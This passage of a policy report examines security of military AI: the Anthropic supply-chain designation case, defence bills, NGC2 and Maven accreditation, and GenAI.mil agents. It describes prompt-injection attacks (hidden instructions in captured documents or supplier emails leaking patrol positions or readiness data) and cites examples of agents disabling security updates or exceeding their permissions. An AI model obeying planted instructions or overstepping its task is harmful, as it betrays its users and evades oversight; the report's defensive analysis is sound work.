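| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
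| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

The department says it cannot depend on a model whose maker may stop it from doing something the department considers lawful and necessary. The appeals court found "ample support" for this position. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that this counts as manipulating the product under FASCSA even without a bad motive. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

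Anthropic argues that openly enforcing a contract's terms is not sabotage, and that the government was punishing it for its public views. Judge Rita Lin accepted both points in the California case. She wrote that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the Washington case. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

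Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They objected that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before issuing the formal determination, which suggested that the reasons came afterwards. They also warned that AI companies would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a ban, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

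Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse expects it to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, contractors have to treat the ban as binding.

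### A compromised product or a dispute over terms

A compromised product and a dispute over terms can both leave a commander without an answer, but they need different responses. A product is compromised when somebody has secretly changed it so that it no longer does what its maker says. In a dispute over terms, the product does what its maker says, but the customer wants something else.

Suppose the brigade's summariser stops producing the paragraph on possible targets. The signals staff compare the model file with the approved copy. If the two differ, the staff should disconnect the summariser, look for an intruder and warn every other brigade that received the same file. If the files match, and the supplier's documents state that the model will not help to select targets for autonomous weapons, there is no intruder to look for. Whoever approved the purchase should have read those documents.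 The army can negotiate with the supplier, buy another model or write the paragraph by hand.

On the public evidence, the Anthropic case is a dispute over terms. The company had stated its restrictions, and the appeals court had no reason to doubt its intentions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's control over training, on updates it could in theory send, and on the model's past refusals of tasks, which Anthropic had later resolved. This does not settle the legal question, because Congress can define a supply-chain risk more broadly than a security engineer would.

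The department did have a real concern about availability, because a model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation is as little use as a crashed server. However, the brigade would face this problem with any supplier that trains restrictions into its models, and ordinary measures address it. Testers can try the tasks that matter and record which ones the model refuses. The signals staff can keep the approved version until they have tested an update. The brigade can also have a second supplier's model ready.

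Because one label covers both situations, an authorising official who sees "supply chain risk" in a file cannot tell from the label whether to search the network for malicious code or call a contracts lawyer. The appeals court's reading may make this problem worse, because the government could now apply the label to other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out.

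### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, between the designation and the rulings, Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI that replaced the Biden-era NSM-25. It directs the department and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists the memorandum's four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, the pillar that concerns security, AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies should protect them from unauthorised interference.

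The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September, to issue policies for governing AI in national security systems. The committee also publishes CNSSI 1253, the instruction from which American military systems take their controls. If the committee added AI requirements to that instruction, programmes would have to meet them, whereas the Tailoring Guide is not binding.

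Agencies also had 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement processes so they can bring in advanced models quickly and from several vendors. Having several vendors reduces the harm when one refuses a task or loses a court case, but it also gives security staff more models to test. The memorandum calls for an AI test range and a joint strategy on risk management and assurance, which would help with this testing if they are ready before the models arrive.

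### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has two proposals that would change how the department manages AI risk after it buys a model. The bill contains the text that the committee's cyber subcommittee put forward in May.

One would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Its unusually good definition of an incident covers cases where an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or seriously degrades a mission, as well as near misses that could have caused significant harm. The person reporting does not have to know whether an enemy was involved. The predictor's order for 4,000 gearboxes would count, and so would the classifier's labelling of farm trailers as rocket launchers, because it sent the brigade down the wrong road.

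Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors at any tier could report in good faith without punishment. An official would sort the reports by whether they need a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the most serious reports, the programme would have to write a corrective plan and show that it had carried out the measures before anyone could continue using the system. It would not have to show that the measures work, which is harder. For prompt injection, the programme could show that an analyst now reads every page, but not that the model had stopped following planted instructions.

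The programme also depends on somebody noticing a failure, so it would mainly help afterwards. Once one brigade found the white stripe that fools the classifier, the rest of the army could hear about it within days, and the annual reports to Congress would give outsiders their first regular figures on how often military AI fails.

The other proposal is a framework for rapid deployment, with the aim of making new AI systems available on the department's central AI platforms within 30 days of public release. It includes security reviews, adversarial testing and a register of each model's versions and security status. It must also fit with the policy and the supplier framework that Congress ordered for fiscal 2026, which will be difficult if neither exists yet.

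Thirty days is enough to run a large set of automated attacks on a language model, especially if testers have prepared them in advance, but probably not enough to test the model with a brigade's documents and tired analysts. If eight suppliers each release a model every three months, and every model spends the full 30 days in testing, the team will have two or three of the year's 32 models under test at any time. A well-staffed team can manage that. But the annual reports would measure how quickly the department evaluates and deploys models, and would not have to count the flaws that testers found or missed, so the department would work on its speed.

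A third provision would extend the department's policy on autonomous weapons to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including target development. The policy would then cover the brigade's classifier if its labels guide artillery, even though people still choose the targets. It would have to include procedures for quickly fielding systems after material changes to their models or data, and require testing in proportion to the risk.

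None of this is law. The House committee approved its bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the NDAA's future uncertain, mainly because of disagreements over spending and Iran. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027.

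### The Senate bill on frontier models

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill aimed at the companies that make the most advanced models, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for.

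A company would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. It would also have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate. These requirements are closer to continuous monitoring than to a certificate that lasts for years, and they would give the department facts that no test of a finished model can provide.

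The seven-day limit is weak because the company decides when a problem becomes material. An engineer might see a model evade a safeguard in March, and the company might not decide until May whether the problem was material. The $100 million threshold also leaves out firms like the brigade's contractor, whose classifier may do more harm on a battlefield than a much larger company's office assistant. A threshold based on the model's use would cover both companies.

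Gillibrand said that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks emphasised theft by foreign adversaries and insiders. The two arguments together may help their bill, because a legislator who shares either concern has a reason to vote for it. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the senators will have to reintroduce theirs unless they can attach it to the defence bill before then.

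## Command systems with many AI services: NGC2 and Maven Smart System

Congress's rules for suppliers treat an AI component mainly as something that one company builds and delivers. On a command platform, the component joins dozens of others that read and write the same data, so one weak component can affect all the rest. One such platform, the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), drew a blunt internal warning in 2025. Another, NATO's Maven Smart System, passed a security review in 2026 against standards that NATO does not publish in detail.

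### The NGC2 prototype

NGC2 replaces separate Army systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one shared pool of data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) lists its four layers as transport, infrastructure, data and applications. Radios and satellite links carry information, computers store and process it, the data layer puts it into a common form, and applications use it to plan drone flights or artillery fire. If a vehicle's position is wrong in the data layer, it is wrong in every application that uses it.

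Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, won a contract of nearly $100 million in July 2025 to build an NGC2 prototype. Its partners included Microsoft, the data analytics company Palantir and several smaller firms. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reports that Anduril boasted that its prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

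### The September 2025 memorandum

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli signed a memorandum calling for the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk". Chiulli cited the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access to it. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the authorising official for the prototype, whose approval the programme needed.

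The table lists the main findings that journalists have published. The controls are from NIST's catalogue, and the last column gives a possible consequence for AI components.

| Finding | Existing control | Possible effect on AI components |
|---|---|---|
| Any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need | AC-3, access enforcement; AC-6, least privilege | One stolen account exposes the data behind every model |
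| No log recorded what users did | AU-2, event logging | Nobody can trace who gave a model false reports |
| The platform hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed | CA-2, control assessments | A hostile application supplies several models with false data |
| One application had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still to assess | RA-5, vulnerability scanning; SI-2, flaw remediation | An intruder uses a flaw to replace a model file |
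| Teams were in a "rush" to add capabilities without oversight or process | CM-3, change control | A retrained model arrives without tests |

The last finding comes from Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The counts of code flaws should be read with some caution, because scanners raise false alarms and an attacker may be able to use only a few of the 200 entries awaiting assessment.

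All five findings are ordinary security failures, and none is specific to AI. The controls that would have prevented them had existed for years, but the programme had not applied them. On this evidence, a force should check that it has applied ordinary security controls before it puts AI into a command system.

The proportion is much weaker evidence of how secure the models were. Code scans and access reviews don't test models, so they would have produced the same list whether the platform's models resisted evasion or were fooled by camouflage netting. The public also knows the memorandum only through journalists' quotations. But even if the models were weak, the ordinary security work would have to come first, because a red team that poisoned a model on a platform without logs could not show the defenders how to spot the next attempt.

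### Replies and repairs

Anduril called the memorandum "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Even if that is true, it doesn't weaken the warning, because Chiulli had rated the platform together with the third-party applications on it.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, presented the memorandum as a sign that the process worked. In *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), he credits streamlined procedures with helping the programme office and the vendor put mitigations in place. He told Stone on 3 October that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that, as far as he knew, one application still had vulnerabilities. A planned test, Ivy Sting, went ahead without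 delay on 15 September, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

That was ten days after the memorandum, long enough to patch some code and switch on logging but a short time to decide which soldiers need which data. The replies describe repairs in general terms and give no results from a second assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the list the Army had dealt with before the test. Congress was not fully reassured either. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the defence bill would withhold half of the programme's development money until the Army secretary sent lawmakers a report.

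### The programme in 2026

By August 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application must now undergo code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the platform, and that scanning continues during use. The Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. These measures directly address the findings on third-party software, but Axios describes only the procedures, not their results.

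Monitoring tools also detected unusual behaviour in one application during a test and quarantined it automatically. This is an improvement on a platform without logs, but the tools would still miss a false label from the brigade's classifier. Quarantine can also cause errors in other applications. If the platform cut off the classifier, new vehicles would stop appearing on the map, and the summariser might report that the north was quiet. The page should therefore show when a component is quarantined, for example with a note that the classifier has labelled no photographs since four o'clock.

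About 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July. Some hardware overheated, connections dropped, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning their tablets. A whiteboard is slow, but it still works when the network fails, and a false label in NGC2 appears on it only if someone copies it there.

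The Army declared the prototyping phase over at the end of that exercise. In June it had already chosen Anduril to lead a common data layer, built on Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry with help from a third company, Raft, according to *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reports that data, applications and AI models will pass through Lattice. One common layer is easier to defend than several, and engineers can fix a flaw once for everyone, but until they do, the flaw affects every division that uses the layer.

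The Army funded the expansion in October, awarding $93.6 million for new applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Anduril received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue work on the data layer. The Army wants to equip all 11 of its divisions within about five years (Smith, 2026, *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*). I Corps is first in line, and its commander hopes to have the system throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027 but told reporters that this depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army plans continuous delivery instead of a conventional production phase, so an authorising official will never have a finished version to assess.

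### Maven Smart System NATO

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed its purchase of Maven Smart System from Palantir on 25 March 2025. The system serves Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists the system's uses as combining intelligence, supporting targeting, planning and speeding up decisions, and includes language models among its tools. The system connects older command systems so that staff can search and combine data previously stored separately.

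The purchase took six months from the outline of the requirement. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that speed "insane by defence standards" and said software is typically out of date by the time a force has bought, certified and deployed it. NATO saved time by approaching only one supplier. In Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, a NATO representative said nine member states were already using Maven. Their experience was useful evidence that the software worked, but weaker evidence that it would be secure with 32 nations' data in it. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, not to test it formally there.

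Some NATO members also worry about relying on one American company. Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira* describes France and Germany as sceptical, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have adopted Palantir's tools. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, replies that NATO owns the data, runs the system on its own servers and controls every software update. Those arrangements would stop a supplier from changing the system overnight, but NATO would still have to replace Palantir's engineers if it fell out with the company.

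### What is known about Maven's security approval

According to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, David's team obtained authority to operate on NATO's secure network in under six months, which he called a record. Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the NATO Security Accreditation Board granted full accreditation for the classified network. David said this allowed NATO to use the system "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities".

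NATO's detailed security directives are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which controls the board required, whether a red team attacked the language models, or what residual risk the board accepted. It is also unclear whether a new or retrained model needs a fresh decision, and whether the approval expires. NCIA's *NATO Software Factory revalidated as trusted platform for secure digital delivery* records that NATO has had to renew the accreditation of another platform, its Software Factory, but Maven's terms could differ. The accreditation shows that a responsible body examined and accepted the system, but it is not public evidence that Maven's models resist attack.

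### Who may connect

National forces can connect their own intelligence and operational systems to Maven. By June 2026, the task force that runs Maven had integrated 15 systems, along with tools from companies in France, Germany, Finland and Britain. NATO's innovation programme had recently picked ten more prototypes from 425 applications. Staff also build software on the platform. At a hackathon described by NCIA (2025), five teams received one day of training, then spent three days building tools for deployment. Maven has more than 10,000 users, and the task force had eight people in mid-2026 and planned to double that number.

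David said in Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed* that full accreditation would let the team add integrations quickly, without going through "accreditation hurdles over and over again". Avoiding repeated accreditation is reasonable for a tool that charts data its users can already see, but riskier for one that passes one model's output to another.

Maven controls access to data through labels attached to each item. A nation that supplies an image can mark it "not for targeting", and a tag keeps the image out of the targeting tools. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, explains the reason for this approach in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*: if a database relies on an outer wall, anyone who gets past the wall can see everything inside. Chiulli had found that problem in NGC2. In *Maven Smart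 System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan reports David as saying that Maven complies with two NATO standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778. The first sets a format for confidentiality labels, and the second sets a way to bind labels to data.

### When a label does not follow the data

Labels work well for original images, but they may not carry over to data that a model derives from those images. For example, an ally might give the brigade a satellite photograph marked "not for targeting", which a classifier reads to place a tank symbol on the shared map. If the symbol does not inherit the tag, the targeting tool can use the symbol even though it could not open the photograph. The ally's condition is then lost without anyone breaking a rule that the software enforces. Public descriptions of Maven do not make clear whether its tags pass to everything a model derives from a tagged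 item.

The obvious remedy is to give each output the strictest label among its inputs, but this would limit how much of the summariser's output the brigade could share with allies. If the summariser reads 30 reports for each page and one report in 20 carries a restriction against such sharing, the chance that a page draws on at least one restricted report is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. The brigade could then share only about one page in five. Staff under pressure would start removing labels by hand and would eventually remove one that was needed.

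Applying the restrictions before the model reads anything is safer. The summariser would write one page from all 30 reports for the brigade's own commander and another from only the unrestricted reports for allies. This doubles the computing work, and allied commanders may plan from different information, but no restricted text enters the allied page. The method fails if engineers have trained the model on restricted reports, because document labels cannot then keep the contents of those reports out of its answers.

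Networks at different classification levels also need a cross-domain solution, which controls what passes between them. The U.S. Army (2024) requires a system authorising official to approve its operation and a network authorising official to approve the connection. Requiring both approvals makes a careless connection less likely. However, a filter that looks for classification markings or particular words could still pass a language model's paraphrase of classified text. For example, "The convoy will avoid the bridge" may reveal the contents of a secret engineering report without repeating any of its words.

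### One false source, several models

Staff often trust a report more when several tools agree, which is sensible if the tools have separate sources. Suppose three applications each wrongly report artillery on 5 per cent of quiet days. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on one quiet day in 8,000 (0.05³). But if all three read the same sensor feed, and an enemy falsifies it well enough to fool them all on one quiet day in 100, they will agree on a false report at least 80 times as often.

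Shared platforms make this more likely because their purpose is to give every application the same data. Buying the applications from different companies does not help if they all depend on one feed. An authorising official could ask for a list of the feeds that more than one model uses and spend the most money on protecting and cross-checking those.

### Approved parts, unapproved whole

Two components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose security staff approve the summariser because it cannot send messages. They separately approve a small program that forwards notes from the map to units outside the headquarters, because it never opens captured documents. A developer then lets the summariser write notes on the map. An enemy plants a document with a hidden instruction to list tonight's patrol positions in a note. The summariser writes the note, and the program forwards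 it over a radio link that the enemy can read.

Both approvals described their components correctly. An interconnection agreement would cover the radio link, but not the new connection between the summariser and the map. To find this weakness, somebody has to trace the data from every untrusted input to everywhere it could go. If a change opens a route from captured documents to an outgoing link, the authorising official should make a new decision, even if the change looks small.

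Testing a combined system is difficult even without AI. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, examined a group of systems that US Cyber Command is joining into one architecture. DOT&E had too little data to make even a preliminary assessment of how well the combined systems work, or to evaluate how well they would withstand a cyberattack.

### A false report goes round the headquarters

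Suppose the brigade exchanges intelligence with an allied brigade through a shared platform, and an enemy has broken into the ally's acoustic sensors, which locate weapons by sound. At five in the morning the sensors report rocket fire from a farm on the northern road. The staff send a drone, and the classifier labels the farm's trailers as rocket launchers with 55 per cent confidence. The map shows the launcher symbol without the score, so from this first step anyone using the map cannot see how uncertain the label is.

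At six, the summariser combines the sensor report and the map into a page that lists two sources for rocket launchers at the farm. The page goes to the allied brigade, whose own language model condenses it into a report and sends that back. At noon, the brigade's summariser counts the allied report as a third source and marks the launchers "confirmed". A planner at division then adds the farm to a list of possible targets, although the evidence is still only one faked sound and one doubtful label.

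At two in the afternoon an analyst finally opens the photograph, sees trailers and deletes the symbol. But the allied report is still on the platform, so the page at six in the evening mentions launchers again, this time based on the sensors and the allied report.

The security staff see nothing wrong throughout the day. The link to the ally is encrypted and authorised, the model files match the approved copies, and every account reads and writes only the data it is permitted to. The controls protect each component and connection, but none checks whether three reports come from three separate observations.

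Maven's data lineage feature, which David describes, could help. It records where each piece of information originated and which applications processed it. Software could use this record to count original observations instead of documents, and to withdraw everything that depended on a deleted label. The record would have to remain intact when the ally's language model merges several sources into one paragraph, and the model may not track which source each sentence came from. The classifier's score would also have to stay attached to the label.

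Lineage would have shown the planner at division one sensor report and one label with 55 per cent confidence, which is a reason to send a patrol before putting a farm on a target list. Lineage would not have revealed that the enemy had faked the sound.

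## Chatbots and agents on military networks: GenAI.mil

NGC2 and Maven run in headquarters, where specialists decide which data and applications may connect. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide service for commercial language models, runs on ordinary office computers and is open to about three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. Since March 2026, they have also been able to build their own agents on it. If an agent reads text from outsiders, an attacker can use prompt injection, which means putting instructions in that text to make the agent use its permissions against its user.

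### Launch, models and users

The department launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Staff saw a pop-up with a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI". DefenseScoop quotes a senior Army official whose office wondered whether an adversary had hacked its computers. The suspicion was sensible, because attackers also send unexpected links. Some staff had not known about the launch, according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth told the whole workforce to use the service every day and to regard AI as a "teammate" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

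OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) notes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Claude would also have been included if not for Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Most of the intended work is paperwork, and the department lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT Mil.

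Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly, though officials count it in different ways. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million people used AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two weeks later, the department's digital and AI office reported that just over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once in its first six months (CDAO, 2026), so "every day" was probably an exaggeration. By late September, the service had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

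All three models are approved for Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The brigade could use GenAI.mil to rewrite a training plan, but not to summarise patrol positions if they are classified. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the platform already hosts products at levels 6 and 7. That is doubtful, because the department's August announcements mention only level 5, and Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, described higher classification levels as a plan.

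The approval covers the environment where the service stores and processes data. OpenAI adds that the data stay in the government's environment and do not train its public models. These safeguards help prevent leaks of sensitive text but do little to protect against harmful text coming in. At the launch, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) described the certified tools as "secure for operational use", but the approval supports that claim only for the servers.

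The approval also does not prevent an AI system from combining harmless records into a sensitive answer. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes a system that combines separately protected maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data to predict which units will struggle over the next 60 days. That prediction may belong on a classified network even if every source was unclassified.

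### Agents that anyone can build

Google added Agent Designer to its part of GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026, as Kelly announced in *Gemini for Government* (2026). The tool lets users build AI agents without programming skills. These agents can carry out multi-step tasks and use several data sources, and staff can share them with their teams "for immediate deployment" (Department of War, *Launch of Agent Designer*).

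A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026) that staff had built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and used them in 1.1 million sessions. A session is one person's use of one agent, so each agent was used about eleven times on average. Some agents serve thousands of people, and others were probably tried once and forgotten. A forgotten agent that still has access to files is a security risk because nobody is monitoring what it does.

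Agents can save a lot of time. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent reduced the time for a spot report, a short message about something just observed, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

One assessor spending an hour on each of the 103,000 agents would need about 60 working years. A sensible review would start with agents that can send or change something, then move on to those with many users. It would need a reliable list of agents, and the public figures differ. In late June, CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands" of deployed agents, and within days Stanley put the number of custom agents at more than 100,000, though the two figures may count different things.

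### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth had ordered this speed. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) made GenAI.mil one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and aimed to offer it at all classification levels. Two of the other projects concern agents. Enterprise Agents is for office work, and Agent Network is for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

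Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. The chief digital and AI officer is to work with the chief information officer on rapid reciprocity for authorisations. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. Anyone who refuses the digital and AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary.

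In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said that such barriers now count as operational risks. That is reasonable, since delay can cost lives. But the memorandum also tells everyone to accept that slowness is worse than imperfect alignment, a comparison that an authorising official is supposed to make separately for each system. The answer for a travel-form assistant should differ from the answer for an agent that helps choose targets.

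The memorandum calls for measures of deployment speed, use and effect on the mission, and for benchmarks of the models' objectivity, but not for any measure of security. The board could in principle waive a test that the Tailoring Guide recommends, because the guide is department policy, but it could not waive a duty that Congress has written into law.

Approval still takes time. In mid-June OpenAI planned to have ChatGPT on the platform in July, but it arrived at the end of August. Edwards also reports a pilot in which AI agents do parts of the authorisation paperwork, which could save assessors a great deal of typing. However, such an agent would read documents written by suppliers, and a supplier that wanted to hide a flaw would have a reason to plant instructions for the agent in them.

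### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of text fragments, called tokens. The sequence usually begins with the developer's standing instructions. The user's request follows, along with earlier parts of the conversation and any documents, search results or tool outputs. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the process. Instructions have no separate channel, so a sentence in a captured document goes through the same calculation as the commander's request.

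Developers put markers around outside text, but the model receives those markers in the same sequence as the text and the instructions. Models learn from examples to give priority to real instructions. They usually do so, but an attacker can keep looking for wording that defeats this tendency.

The problem is worse with military documents because many of them consist of instructions. If a patrol captures an enemy order for a company to move at dawn, the summariser should report the order, not follow it. A filter that removed every command from captured papers would also remove their most valuable intelligence.

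A filter that looks only for suspicious commands is more practical, but it misses some planted instructions and flags some harmless documents. Suppose it stops 90 per cent of planted instructions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless documents. With 500 harmless documents a day, an analyst has ten false alarms to clear. If an enemy plants 20 differently worded documents and the filter's misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, though the model may still ignore the instructions in it.

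Prompt injection can be direct, where a user types the harmful instruction, or indirect, where an attacker places it in an email, file or web page that someone later asks a model to read. An attacker using the indirect method does not need an account. At launch, Gemini on GenAI.mil checked its answers against Google Search. The department presented this as a way to reduce invented answers, which is reasonable, but it also brings in text that anyone can publish.

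Many agents also keep a memory between tasks, so an instruction they read in a document on Monday may influence what they do on Thursday, after the document is gone.

### Why access control is not enough

Suppose the brigade's logistics officer builds an agent to answer suppliers' emails about deliveries. The agent has the officer's permissions, which include opening the vehicle readiness file and writing to suppliers. A supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to send the readiness figures, and the agent includes them in its reply. The system allows this because the account is permitted to open the file and email the supplier. Access control determines which actions an account may take, but not whether the officer or an outsider's email prompted them.

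Better access control does solve a related problem, in which an agent has more rights than the person who instructs it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that installs software updates on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply an update and tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs, which the insider had no right to delete. Checking the insider's rights as well as the agent's would have blocked the deletion. In the brigade, the agent's actions would pass the same check, because the logistics officer holds every right that the agent used.

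The leak in the brigade was possible only because the agent read a stranger's text, had access to a sensitive file and could send messages. The officer could prevent such a leak by keeping the readiness file away from the agent, but would then have to answer some suppliers by hand. This would protect confidentiality, but a planted instruction could still make the agent confirm a false delivery date, because confirming dates is its job.

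### The allied guidance on agents

Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which NCSC-NZ dates to 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks of agentic AI into five groups.

| Risk | What goes wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker who controls a minor tool uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments |
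| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | A support agent goes on using old permissions after an attacker takes over its scheduling component |
| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted | An agent that must keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand tasks back and forth until resources run short, then accept each other's invented results |
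| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs do not explain it |

Only the behaviour group is mainly about the model. Security staff have dealt with excessive access and poor configuration for decades, and the agencies want organisations to manage AI within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. But they also warn that rules designed for people do not always work for agents, and that reliable validation is "nearly impossible" with current evaluation methods. In the procurement example, the logs look legitimate because the attacker acts through a trusted account.

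The six agencies' firmest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. One of the six, the US National Security Agency, is part of the Department of Defense. Four months before the guidance came out, the department's strategy had called for agents that support the kill chain, which is not a low-risk task. Even office agents on GenAI.mil may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive by definition. The guidance is not binding, so an authorising official can approve such uses, but should have to explain in writing why the advice does not apply.

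The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. For example, cancelling a weekly brigade report that nobody reads is safer than automating it.

### What the measures cost

The agencies recommend dozens of measures. Four of them would matter most to the brigade.

**Limited permissions.** An agent should have only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is done. A central service should check the agent's permissions again at every request. These limits reduce the damage from a successful injection more dependably than any filter, but they also make the agent less flexible. If the logistics agent may write to only six suppliers, it cannot contact a seventh in an emergency until somebody extends the list. The agent also stops working if the central service is at division and the satellite link drops, so the brigade would need a local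 copy of the service on its truck.

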